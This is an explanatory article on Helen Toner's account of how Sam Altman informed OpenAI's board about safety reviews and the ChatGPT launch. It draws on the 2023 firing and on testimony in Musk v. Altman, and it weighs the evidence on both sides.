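# Helen Toner's account of what OpenAI's board was told about safety

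## OpenAI's board, its safety reviews and the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI launched its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. In November 2023, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and three other OpenAI directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and she left the board. In May 2024, Toner said publicly that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, the defined steps a model must pass before release. Bret Taylor, by then the chair of OpenAI's board, responded by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Two years later, sworn testimony in the trial Musk v. Altman added details that neither Toner nor OpenAI had given.

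How serious her complaint is depends on what the directors' job was and how they got their information. Both result from OpenAI's unusual legal structure.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and several other backers announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research venture. Its first board had two members, Altman and Musk, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). Altman said at the time that he liked the nonprofit form partly because he would owe no duty to shareholders. Musk left the board in 2018 and effectively stopped funding the project. By then OpenAI's leaders had realised how much computing power advanced models would need and what it would cost. In 2019 they set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit to raise capital.

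The directors governed OpenAI Inc., the nonprofit. OpenAI Inc. owned a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, which held the majority of OpenAI LLC, with Microsoft as the minority owner. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed cap, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Whoever controlled the nonprofit's board therefore controlled all the entities below it, including the business that sold ChatGPT.

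This is close to the reverse of how start-ups normally work. Venture capital firms usually get board seats in exchange for their money, which lets them hire and fire management. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023 without getting a seat. The independent directors, those who were not company executives, owned no shares in OpenAI, but this small group could dismiss its head.

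The board was supposed to use its power to advance OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023), the statement that announced the firing, called the nonprofit the governing body for all of OpenAI's activities. It described the board's "fundamental governance responsibility" as advancing the mission and preserving the principles of the company's Charter.

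David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained to the jury in Musk v. Altman what such a duty involves. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he testified that directors owe a nonprofit care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. He said they oversee the nonprofit's managers rather than managing it themselves, and that one of their most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, whom they may properly discharge if he is not advancing the mission. Schizer was Musk's expert, paid $1,500 an hour, and OpenAI's lawyer stressed that he knew nothing about AI technology. The reported cross-examination focused on his expertise and the nonprofit's present wealth, and did not dispute his description of a director's duties.

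A board that oversees a company without managing it has a weakness, because it relies on others to tell it what is going on. OpenAI's independent directors had other work. Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, the question-and-answer site, Toner worked at Georgetown, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Part-time directors do not normally attend the meetings where staff settle a launch date or decide whether a model needs more testing. They hear about these decisions from executives, above all the chief executive.

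McCauley, who joined the board in November 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors, but that it needed the organisation's leadership to keep the board informed. An ordinary board can check what the chief executive says against revenue and audited accounts. Directors charged with safety have far fewer such measures, so a wrong answer about a safety review could go unnoticed for a long time.

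### Who sat on the board

OpenAI named the remaining directors in its statement of 17 November 2023 and said which were independent, so the board's membership at the firing is known. For the launch of ChatGPT a year earlier, the list below is based on public announcements of directors joining and leaving.

| Director | Position | ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | Altman's firing, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
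| Sam Altman | Executive: chief executive | Member | Member until dismissed |
| Greg Brockman | Executive: president | Member (chair) | Member (chair) until the firing |
| Ilya Sutskever | Executive: chief scientist | Member | Member |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent: head of Quora | Member | Member |
| Tasha McCauley | Independent: technology entrepreneur | Member | Member |
| Helen Toner | Independent: Georgetown researcher | Member | Member |
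| Reid Hoffman | Independent: co-founder of LinkedIn | Member | Had left |
| Will Hurd | Independent: former US congressman | Member | Had left |
| Shivon Zilis | Independent: executive at Neuralink, a Musk company | Member | Had left |

Independents held six of nine seats at the launch. Hoffman, Hurd and Zilis all left during 2023 and nobody had replaced them by November, which brought the independents down to three of six. That was no longer a majority, and a vote against Altman now needed an executive on its side. Sutskever supplied it. He later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year beforehand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. (The 17 November statement describes a majority-independent board. This was true only once Altman and Brockman were off it.)

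In the table, "independent" means only that a director was not an OpenAI executive. Zilis, whom Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, identified as a former board member, is the mother of four of Musk's children, and she kept her relationship with him secret from Altman and Brockman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. Three of the directors worked at OpenAI and saw its products from the inside, so when a former director says that the board did not know something, she may not mean all of its members.

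### The Deployment Safety Board

Some of Toner's allegations concern the Deployment Safety Board, or DSB, an internal panel that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review powerful models before release. Despite the similar name, it was not the board of directors or one of its committees. Most of what the two companies have disclosed about the DSB is in a few paragraphs they wrote in October 2023 for an AI safety summit in Britain.

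*Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* dated the DSB's processes to 2021. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and the DSB reviewed any model that crossed one before it was first released or later deployed in a product. Staff prepared a file for the DSB on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. Where appropriate, the file covered adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and evaluations by outsiders. The review also examined what the model could do. Microsoft then did its own safety review of the model as built into a product.

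OpenAI (2023) wrote in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* that the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". The panel had no say over whether to train a model. OpenAI also called GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, the "first eligible deployment". If that is right, the original ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, never came under the DSB, and the complaint about its launch is separate from the complaints about safety reviews. Microsoft wrote that the process had covered "several frontier models, including GPT-4". The two accounts are consistent if the other models came after GPT-4, but neither company listed them.

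The verb "approves" suggests that a model could not be released without the DSB's approval. Yet neither company explained what would follow a refusal, whether a chief executive could overrule the DSB, or who prevailed if OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam, summarising an investigation by the New Yorker, reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval and against OpenAI's advice. Most likely, both companies treated approval as a requirement, but the DSB had no evident means of enforcing it on a partner that went ahead without it.

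The public record has other gaps. In their October 2023 accounts, neither company named the DSB's members, set out its voting rules or gave the thresholds. Nor did either explain whether a new version of a model the DSB had already reviewed needed a second review. That omission matters because several of the later allegations are about features and variants of GPT-4. An update to the forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* links to the companies' own descriptions of the DSB and adds only that the details "are opaque".

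The nonprofit's directors did not review models, and their strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive. When describing the DSB, neither company mentioned any way for its findings to reach the directors. It seems that a director who wanted to know whether a model had passed would have had to ask the executives. A month after the firing, OpenAI announced a plan to change this. According to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023), a new advisory group would send safety reports to both the executives and the directors. The executives would still decide on releases, but the directors could reverse their decisions.

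### The firing, 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. The directors wrote that they had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They said this had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities and that they no longer had confidence in his leadership.

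The directors gave no example. Their charge was about information, which part-time directors cannot supply for themselves, but nobody outside could tell what Altman was supposed to have withheld or misstated, or whether it had anything to do with safety, so the press speculated. One press source that Fan and Nguyen cite attributed the break to a clash between commercial ambitions and the nonprofit mission. Reuters linked it to a research breakthrough called Q*, but other reports soon disputed that theory, as the Scientific American opinion piece *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* noted within weeks.

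The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It removed Brockman as chair but intended him to stay on as president; he quit the same day. According to him, Murati was the only member of management who had known in advance. By 18 November there were reports that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back. On the 19th Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, replaced Murati as interim chief executive.

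On 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, by Fan and Nguyen's count, signed an open letter to the board, including Murati. They threatened to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both and then resigned. They accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI and rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to take account of safety. They also asked for two new lead independent directors and proposed Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. Hurd had been on the board until earlier that year.

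Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, and by the 22nd he and Brockman had their jobs back. The new board had three members: Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, who became its chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the previous six to stay. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, later testified that the change had worried her because the new members lacked the safety experience of the directors they replaced.

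Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, at the end of the WilmerHale review. Deliso (2024) reported in *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board* that three other directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

### Musk v. Altman

Much of the sworn evidence about these events comes from a lawsuit over a different question. Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024 for betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of the for-profit conversion that OpenAI had completed in October 2025, and the removal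 of Altman and Brockman. OpenAI dismissed the suit as sour grapes from the owner of a competitor, xAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the case in federal court in Oakland, California, with a nine-member advisory jury. Jury selection was on 27 April 2026 and opening statements were the next day. The evidence closed on 13 May, and on 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Altman, Taylor and Sutskever were among the witnesses. Toner, McCauley and Murati testified by video deposition, which is sworn testimony recorded before a trial that lawyers may play to the jury. Fortune (2026) listed Toner and McCauley among those the jurors heard. The jurors saw selected segments of McCauley's deposition, and Musk's lawyers later cited the former insiders' testimony when they cross-examined Altman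 about his honesty.

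## What Toner said, and what she left out

In an interview on 7 December 2023, about two weeks after Altman's return, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the directors had fired him because they no longer trusted him, and that safety was not the reason. According to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a republished copy of the interview, she declined to explain in detail why the four directors had voted as they did or to answer questions about her own dealings with Altman. She said the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission".

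The one story she did tell was that, while employees were demanding Altman's return, a lawyer for OpenAI told the directors that they would breach their fiduciary duties (the legal obligations a director owes the organisation) if the company fell apart, and that they had to resign at once. Fortune (2023) highlighted her description of this as an "intimidation tactic". Toner had answered that the company's collapse would be "consistent with the mission", since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and that purpose did not depend on one company's survival.

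The Journal's anonymous sources gave more detail. They said Altman had tried to get Toner off the board after she co-wrote a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic, a competitor, than to OpenAI, and that he had misled one director about what another thought of Toner. They also described a series of actions that had gradually worn down the directors' trust. So within three weeks of the firing, the Journal had published the argument Toner later made under her own name.

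### The Economist article

Toner made her fuller statements in May 2024, more than two months after the WilmerHale review ended. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that when she shared her podcast interview that month, she called it her first long one since the investigation had closed. She may have been waiting for the investigation to finish.

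The article came first, in the Economist of 26 May. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) argued for government regulation and used OpenAI as their example. They had joined the board hoping its structure might be a model for others. They now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that if any company could have governed itself successfully, OpenAI would have.

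Toner and McCauley used their charges against Altman to support that larger argument. They wrote that his "long-standing patterns" of behaviour had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols" (quoted in VCPost, 2024). They also wrote that senior leaders, whom they did not name, had told the board that he cultivated, in the leaders' words, "a toxic culture of lying". On the podcast two days later Toner described two executives, so "senior leaders" may have meant only those two.

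### Four examples and three charges

The TED AI Show released its interview with Toner on 28 May. She told the host, Bilawal Sidhu, that for years Altman had kept the board from doing its job by "withholding information", "misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and, in some cases, "outright lying to the board".

Withholding information, misrepresenting it and lying are separate charges that need different proof. Withholding means Altman didn't tell the directors something he should have. Misrepresenting means he gave them a false picture, whether or not he intended to. To show that he lied, Toner would have to show that he knew what he said was false. She gave four examples, and Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* printed the transcript.

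| Example | What Toner said Altman did | Charge it supports | Details she gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT | Did not tell the board beforehand | Withholding | November 2022; the directors learned of it on Twitter |
| OpenAI Startup Fund | Did not tell the board he owned it, while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI | Withholding and misrepresenting | The fund's name; no date |
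| Safety processes | Gave the board inaccurate information | Misrepresenting | "On multiple occasions" |
| Toner's paper | Lied to other directors to push her off the board | Lying | Late October 2023; no names |

Toner used the word "lying" for only one of her four examples, a dispute over her own board seat. She called what Altman told the board about safety processes "inaccurate", which leaves open whether he knew he was wrong. The accusation of lying, which made the headlines, was therefore most clearly supported by the example least related to safety.

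The safety example is also the vaguest. Toner said Altman had given the directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI, which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked or what might need to change. She named no process, date or model. She did not say what the inaccuracy was, or whether OpenAI had released anything without a review it should have had. A listener had no way of telling that she might mean the Deployment Safety Board. Her complaint was about oversight, and it could be true even if every model OpenAI released was harmless. (The words "small number" carry a second criticism, this one of the company: it had few such steps to begin with.)

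Toner published no documents in 2024. "I can't share all the examples," she told Sidhu, without saying why, and she offered the one about her paper because the press had already covered it. She said two executives had sent the board "screenshots and documentation" of Altman lying and manipulating people, but the public could not read them. The lack of public evidence is a fair objection to her account as it stood then, because her audience had to trust that the examples she withheld were at least as good as the four she gave. Still, her claims about ChatGPT and the fund were concrete enough for OpenAI to deny, and Transformer noted that Taylor's reply did not address her specific claims.

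### What she added under oath

More details of the safety complaint emerged later. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reported that Altman told the board in winter 2022 that three enhancements to GPT-4 had been approved, and that Toner later learned only one had. Tech Brew described a New Yorker investigation based partly on memos by Sutskever that were not public in 2024. Most of what Toner herself added is in a deposition she gave in 2025. Parts of it became public in January 2026, and Heath (2026) quoted long passages in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

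McCauley's deposition, in the same batch, helps explain what Toner meant by "on multiple occasions". McCauley agreed that three incidents involving safety reviews had counted against Altman: the GPT-4 enhancements, a test of GPT-4 in India that he had not disclosed, and a claim that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, from review. The lawyer described each incident and she confirmed it, so the wording is mostly the lawyer's. The incidents amount to somewhat less than Toner's phrase suggests. The India complaint is about something Altman did not disclose, and the directors saw the GPT-4 Turbo claim in screenshots, so he may have made it to somebody else.

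Toner also described incidents that she had left out of the podcast. The longest account concerns D'Angelo, who by her account became a more active director after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022. Over the following months, the directors discussed which outside interests should disqualify a board member. They decided that the test should be close involvement with a company that trained its own advanced language models. In April 2023, Altman emailed them that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that ran on other companies' models, including OpenAI's, but Quora did not train its own.

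When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner called Altman, who agreed to raise this with D'Angelo, and the issue "seemed to go away". She found out later that Altman had not really tried to solve the problem and had objected only to Poe's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that he and Brockman "were sort of searching for an excuse" to remove someone who was governing more actively.

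Each step in that story has an ordinary explanation. A director whose product runs on a competitor's models has a conflict of some kind, and a busy chief executive can easily put off an awkward conversation. But the reason for removing D'Angelo changed once Toner questioned it, which favours her reading.

Two other incidents have less to do with honesty. Altman proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars, apparently of his own money, to one of Will Hurd's campaigns while expecting Hurd to return to the board. He dropped the idea when Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, and Toner called it a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". But the directors knew of the plan in time to object, so it is poor evidence of concealment. Toner also agreed with a questioner that Altman had stalled on adding an AI safety expert to the board. The candidates included the researchers Dan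 Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups. That disagreement was about what the board was for, and is not in itself evidence of deception.

The jury watched Toner's deposition on 6 and 7 May 2026. "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause," she said in the extract Fortune quoted, and she listed Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight. The version in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* also includes two senior managers' concerns about "his manipulation of board processes". Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, said the testimony portrayed directors who were routinely left uninformed.

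*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If she meant the DSB, as seems likely, she accused Altman of misreporting a process that she herself considered rough.

Toner added to her account between 2023 and 2026, but her main claim was always that the directors could not trust what Altman told them. Press reports differ on how she said she first heard of ChatGPT, but they agree that she said Altman had not told her. A more serious difficulty is that in December 2023 she said safety was not the reason for firing Altman, yet in May 2024 she complained about safety processes. The two statements are compatible if the first was about whether OpenAI's products were dangerous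 and the second was about whether the directors could find out. She had already hinted at this in December, when she said that dismissing Altman over trust was consistent with the board's duty to see that AI systems are built responsibly. McCauley's evidence also supports this reading, since she listed false or missing information about safety reviews among the reasons for the firing.

In between, Toner addressed the same theme more broadly. In September 2024, she told a US Senate subcommittee that she would focus on topics where discussion inside the leading AI companies differs from public discussion (Toner, 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*).

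### Do the incidents add up?

Toner conceded on the podcast that no single incident was decisive, and that Altman could offer "some kind of innocuous sounding explanation" for any one of them. After years of this, all four directors concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Because he was their "main conduit to the company", they could not oversee it without being able to rely on him.

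This argument does not require proof that any particular statement was a lie. Directors do not need a criminal court's standard of proof to decide whether to keep a chief executive, and a chief executive is of little use to part-time directors as a source of information if they have to check every answer.

Some invented numbers show when such reasoning works. Suppose a director initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the chief executive habitually misleads the board. Suppose also that each suspicious incident is twice as likely with a misleading executive as with a careless one. One incident raises the probability to about 18%, which is weak grounds for firing anyone. Four unrelated incidents raise it to 64%.

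Adding up the incidents overstates the evidence if they are related. Altman may have told the directors little about anything, in which case his silence about ChatGPT and his silence about the fund are largely the same fact counted twice. Toner's own testimony partly supports this. Robertson and colleagues reported that she was not surprised that nobody had told her about ChatGPT, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things".

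It also goes wrong if the director's mind is already made up. A director who reads every ambiguous act as deceit would see the same pattern in an honest man, so her list should not persuade anyone else, however long it gets. There are signs that Toner was already suspicious. She and Altman had clashed often since she joined in 2021, according to the Journal's anonymous sources. By her own account, the effort to remove her came when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him", so they judged it when they were least inclined to be generous. She also chose the examples, and her account leaves out the many true things Altman must have told the board over the years.

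Even so, the directors learned of the incidents in unconnected ways, so suspicion alone does not explain the whole list. They heard about ChatGPT from outside the company's leadership. D'Angelo began asking about the Startup Fund after founders and investors at a dinner asked him how it worked. Several directors compared what Altman had told each of them about Toner.

Toner testified that the concerns of two executives, Murati and Sutskever, had materially advanced the board's own, according to The Verge (2026). Their concerns are weaker evidence than those of two independent witnesses, since by some accounts Murati supplied much of the material in Sutskever's 52-page memo. But unlike Toner, both worked with Altman every day. Two other accusations from that May, which Hetzner saw as further support, add little because neither was about what Altman told the directors. The safety researcher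 Jan Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities, and Scarlett Johansson complained about a chatbot voice that resembled hers.

Altman had explained incidents one at a time over the years, but the directors skipped the obvious test of putting the whole list to him. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Toner, questioned about the board's process, testified that neither he nor Brockman had a chance to give his side and that the board did not pull their personnel files. Her reason, given on the podcast, was that Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board if he had had any inkling of its plans. That is a practical reason for secrecy, but once directors decide that a man's word is worthless, nothing he says in his defence can change their minds.

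Toner's argument therefore shows more convincingly that the directors had reason to stop relying on Altman than that he lied to them. That reason was enough for a board that had to decide whether to keep him, but whether he lied depends on the individual incidents.

### Why the staff wanted him back

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return, which is odd if he was so hard to trust. Toner's first explanation was that they had faced a false choice. They heard that either Altman would come back at once, with a new board he chose and no accountability, or OpenAI would be destroyed. She said some stood to make a lot of money from an upcoming sale of employee shares, while others loved their teams or did not want to lose their jobs.

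Two of Altman's internal critics have since given sworn evidence that fits this. Sutskever said he withdrew his support for the firing because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". Murati testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". But she also gave a reason Toner had not, which was that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

Toner's second answer was that employees were afraid. She said they had seen Altman retaliate against critics, and that those with bad experiences kept quiet in case he stayed in power. She named nobody and described no act of retaliation. Her claim is hard to test because both frightened and contented employees would have signed the letter.

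She then turned to Altman's earlier career, which explains little about the staff but extends the pattern beyond OpenAI. Citing press reports, she said that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had fired him and that managers at Loopt, his first company, had twice asked its board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". If the reports are right, they are evidence against blaming the trouble on the personalities on OpenAI's board. Toner had no first-hand knowledge of either episode, and she qualified her claim about Loopt with "apparently".

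## The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on the web on 30 November 2022. It described ChatGPT simply as a model that "interacts in a conversational way", and the launch was relatively quiet, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, was already several months old, but people with no technical background could now type a question and get an answer.

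The Atlantic reported that OpenAI's staff thought of ChatGPT's launch as a "low-key research preview", and that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had happened. Some who knew bet on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Within weeks it was a hit. In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) wrote that ChatGPT had attracted "attention and users on an unprecedented scale".

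Toner's claim that the board learned of the launch from Twitter became the best known of her allegations, partly because of ChatGPT's later success. The launch looked far smaller in November 2022 than it did to readers in 2024, who would picture directors missing the most important product launch in years.

### Who did not know

"The board was not informed in advance about that," Toner said of the launch on the podcast. This can hardly be literally true, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors themselves. She may have meant that nobody told the six independent directors, or that nobody formally notified the board by writing to the directors or putting the launch on an agenda. The second could be true even if one of the independent directors had heard about the launch in conversation.

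On either reading, Altman's seat on the board does not invalidate Toner's criticism, because the independent directors were there to oversee him and could not use what he knew unless he shared it.

That summer, the independent directors had seen a demonstration of GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. But they had not been told that OpenAI was about to release a chatbot.

Microsoft's leaders may have known more. The trial exhibits that Heath described include a draft chapter of a book that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was co-writing in 2023. It says that Altman demonstrated "a forthcoming release of ChatGPT powered by GPT-4" at a dinner at Bill Gates's home on 24 August 2022. The chapter is weak evidence that Microsoft knew about the November launch, because the co-authors were writing after ChatGPT had become famous and could easily have applied the name to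 an earlier demonstration of GPT-4. If Altman did tell a business partner about the launch three months ahead, it would be awkward for him, because he failed to tell his own board.

### What the directors said under oath

Reporters who watched Toner's deposition in court gave different accounts of how she learned of ChatGPT's release. Robertson and colleagues wrote that she saw screenshots on Twitter. Slashdot, quoting Business Insider, reported that she first heard of it when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about the release. The news site Local News Matters (2026) reported that the board had not known beforehand about "ChatGPT-4". That was probably a mix-up of ChatGPT and GPT-4, since Toner had seen GPT-4 demonstrated months before its release.

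The Twitter version and the employee version are compatible, because the other director could have passed on the employee's question at about the time the screenshots were circulating. If the employee did ask, somebody inside OpenAI thought the directors should know about the launch and suspected they didn't.

Toner was not surprised that nobody had told her about the launch. She said this led her to believe that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". One omission is weak evidence of his motives, since he may have thought the launch too minor to mention. The staff's bets suggest that they also thought it was minor.

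A lawyer asked McCauley whether Altman's failure to inform the board before ChatGPT's release was one of the incidents behind his dismissal, and she answered only "Yes". She accepted the question's premise that he had not informed them, but in the published extract she did not describe how she herself had found out about the launch.

Zilis, who was a director at the time of the launch, gave her evidence in person. She testified that she and the "entire board" had "voiced extreme concern" that the release had happened "without any semblance of board communication". It was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally, according to Robertson and colleagues. She also said that the directors had discussed the matter at a board meeting, as AIChief's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman*, a repost of The Verge's courtroom coverage, recorded. (By "entire board" she presumably did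 not mean Altman.)

Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) described Zilis's complaint as a sign of turmoil while the company was preparing the release, which would mean that the directors knew about ChatGPT in advance. This looks like a loose summary. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*, reported that she complained about a release that went ahead without anyone first informing the board.

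Zilis is a useful witness because she left the board before the firing and so, unlike Toner and McCauley, has no decision of her own to defend. But she had other reasons to help Musk. She had family and business ties to him, his lawyers represented her, and she had once been a party to the lawsuit herself. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, repeatedly showed the jury where Zilis's answers differed from her deposition, and remarked that her "long-lost memories have since been recovered". The reported challenges were mostly about Musk's dealings with OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and none concerned notice of ChatGPT.

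She also had some reason to be grateful to Altman. Brockman testified that other directors wanted her off the board when they learned who the father of her children was, and that he and Altman voted to keep her. After the firing, she texted Altman her support. She is a more credible witness on this point than her ties to Musk would suggest.

"Extreme concern" may still overstate how the directors felt. They kept Altman for another year, and in 2023 Zilis voted to approve Microsoft's $10 billion investment. She said a different episode, a proposed deal with the fusion company Helion Energy, had left a feeling in the pit of her stomach. Altman and Brockman had both invested in Helion and had disclosed their investments to the board.

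Altman also testified about ChatGPT, but the testimony Lopatto (2026) reported was about the period after its launch. He called 2023 "the beginning of the inflection", when it became clear that OpenAI would need much more computing power for research and for the models the public was using. This testimony neither supports nor contradicts the directors' account.

### The "research project" reply

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, members of the new board, replied to Toner and McCauley in the Economist in 2024, mostly about the WilmerHale review. They also wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a "research project" to learn how useful its models were in conversation. GPT-3.5, they said, had already been available for more than eight months.

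Taylor and Summers did not deny Toner's claim that nobody had told the directors. They gave reasons why nobody had needed to. Neither man was on the board in 2022, so they could not speak from memory, but they had chaired the committee that oversaw a review of more than 30,000 documents. An email or a set of minutes showing that the directors had known would have settled the matter, and they did not mention one. This suggests that no such document exists, but only weakly, because a company may have good reasons not to argue with a former director point by point.

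Their stronger argument is that the model was not new. Developers had already had months to discover anything dangerous GPT-3.5 could do. The launch did not give anyone a more capable system, so a director worried about dangerous capabilities had little new to worry about.

But ChatGPT succeeded because it made an existing model easy for the public to use. The release changed how many people used the model and how they might misuse or rely on it, so the model's age was a poor guide to the consequences. Taylor and Summers could fairly answer that hardly anyone had foreseen this. That defends Altman's judgement at the time, but it would apply equally if ChatGPT had run on a new model that nobody expected to be popular.

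The phrase "research project" describes why OpenAI released the chatbot, but a board might still want to hear about an experiment that enrols the general public, particularly if its job is to see that AI benefits that public.

Musk's lawyers wrote in a filing, which Heath quoted, that OpenAI had begun negotiating a new $10 billion investment with Microsoft that summer, and that Microsoft had told Altman OpenAI needed to generate $100 million in revenue to secure it. After ChatGPT became a hit, Nadella urged Altman to release a paid version. This is an opponent's account, and it does not show that Altman launched ChatGPT to please Microsoft. But the directors would soon vote on the investment, and a public test of the usefulness of OpenAI's models was clearly relevant to it.

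### Should the directors have heard?

The case for treating the lapse as minor begins with the limits of a director's attention. A board that heard about every demonstration and feature would soon stop reading. Someone has to decide what is important enough to report, and can only go by what is known on the day. On 30 November 2022, ChatGPT was a modest trial of an old model. Even some of the safety staff were unaware of it, which suggests that Altman had not singled out the directors to be kept in the dark. (It also means that the employees most likely to have warned the board could not have done so.)

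In 2024 some commentators who otherwise accepted Toner's case against Altman thought he should have told the board about the launch, but that the omission alone was not a big deal. Toner never claimed that it was decisive. When Field and Lopatto summarised the testimony on why the directors had removed Altman, they listed the Startup Fund first and ChatGPT last.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, about complaints that OpenAI had launched products without the board's knowledge. Schizer answered that a board and a chief executive need to work together to make sure the organisation follows its mission. "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem," he said, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*.

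Schizer's opinion supports Toner less directly than it seems to. Molo put the questions to him as hypotheticals, and Schizer assumed that Musk's side would prove the facts in them. One question was about Microsoft testing a version of GPT-4 without the proper safety review, so he may have had that in mind more than ChatGPT. "Withholding" also implies that Altman owed the directors the information, which is disputed in the case of ChatGPT.

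Schizer was firmest about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. The Mendocino Voice reported him as saying that if Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none, a board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe. The principle that a good outcome does not excuse bad conduct is sound. It means Altman cannot defend his silence about ChatGPT by citing the successful launch, but it also keeps his critics from treating that silence as worse because ChatGPT became enormous.

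OpenAI called its own experts to rebut Schizer. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, said Schizer's testimony was repeatedly in error or flatly wrong. However, the specific criticisms that Local News Matters reported were about whether OpenAI's transactions had been fair to the nonprofit. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, testified that 92% of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, and that in most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit did. One of his examples was the trust that runs a school for underprivileged children in Pennsylvania and owns the Hershey chocolate company.

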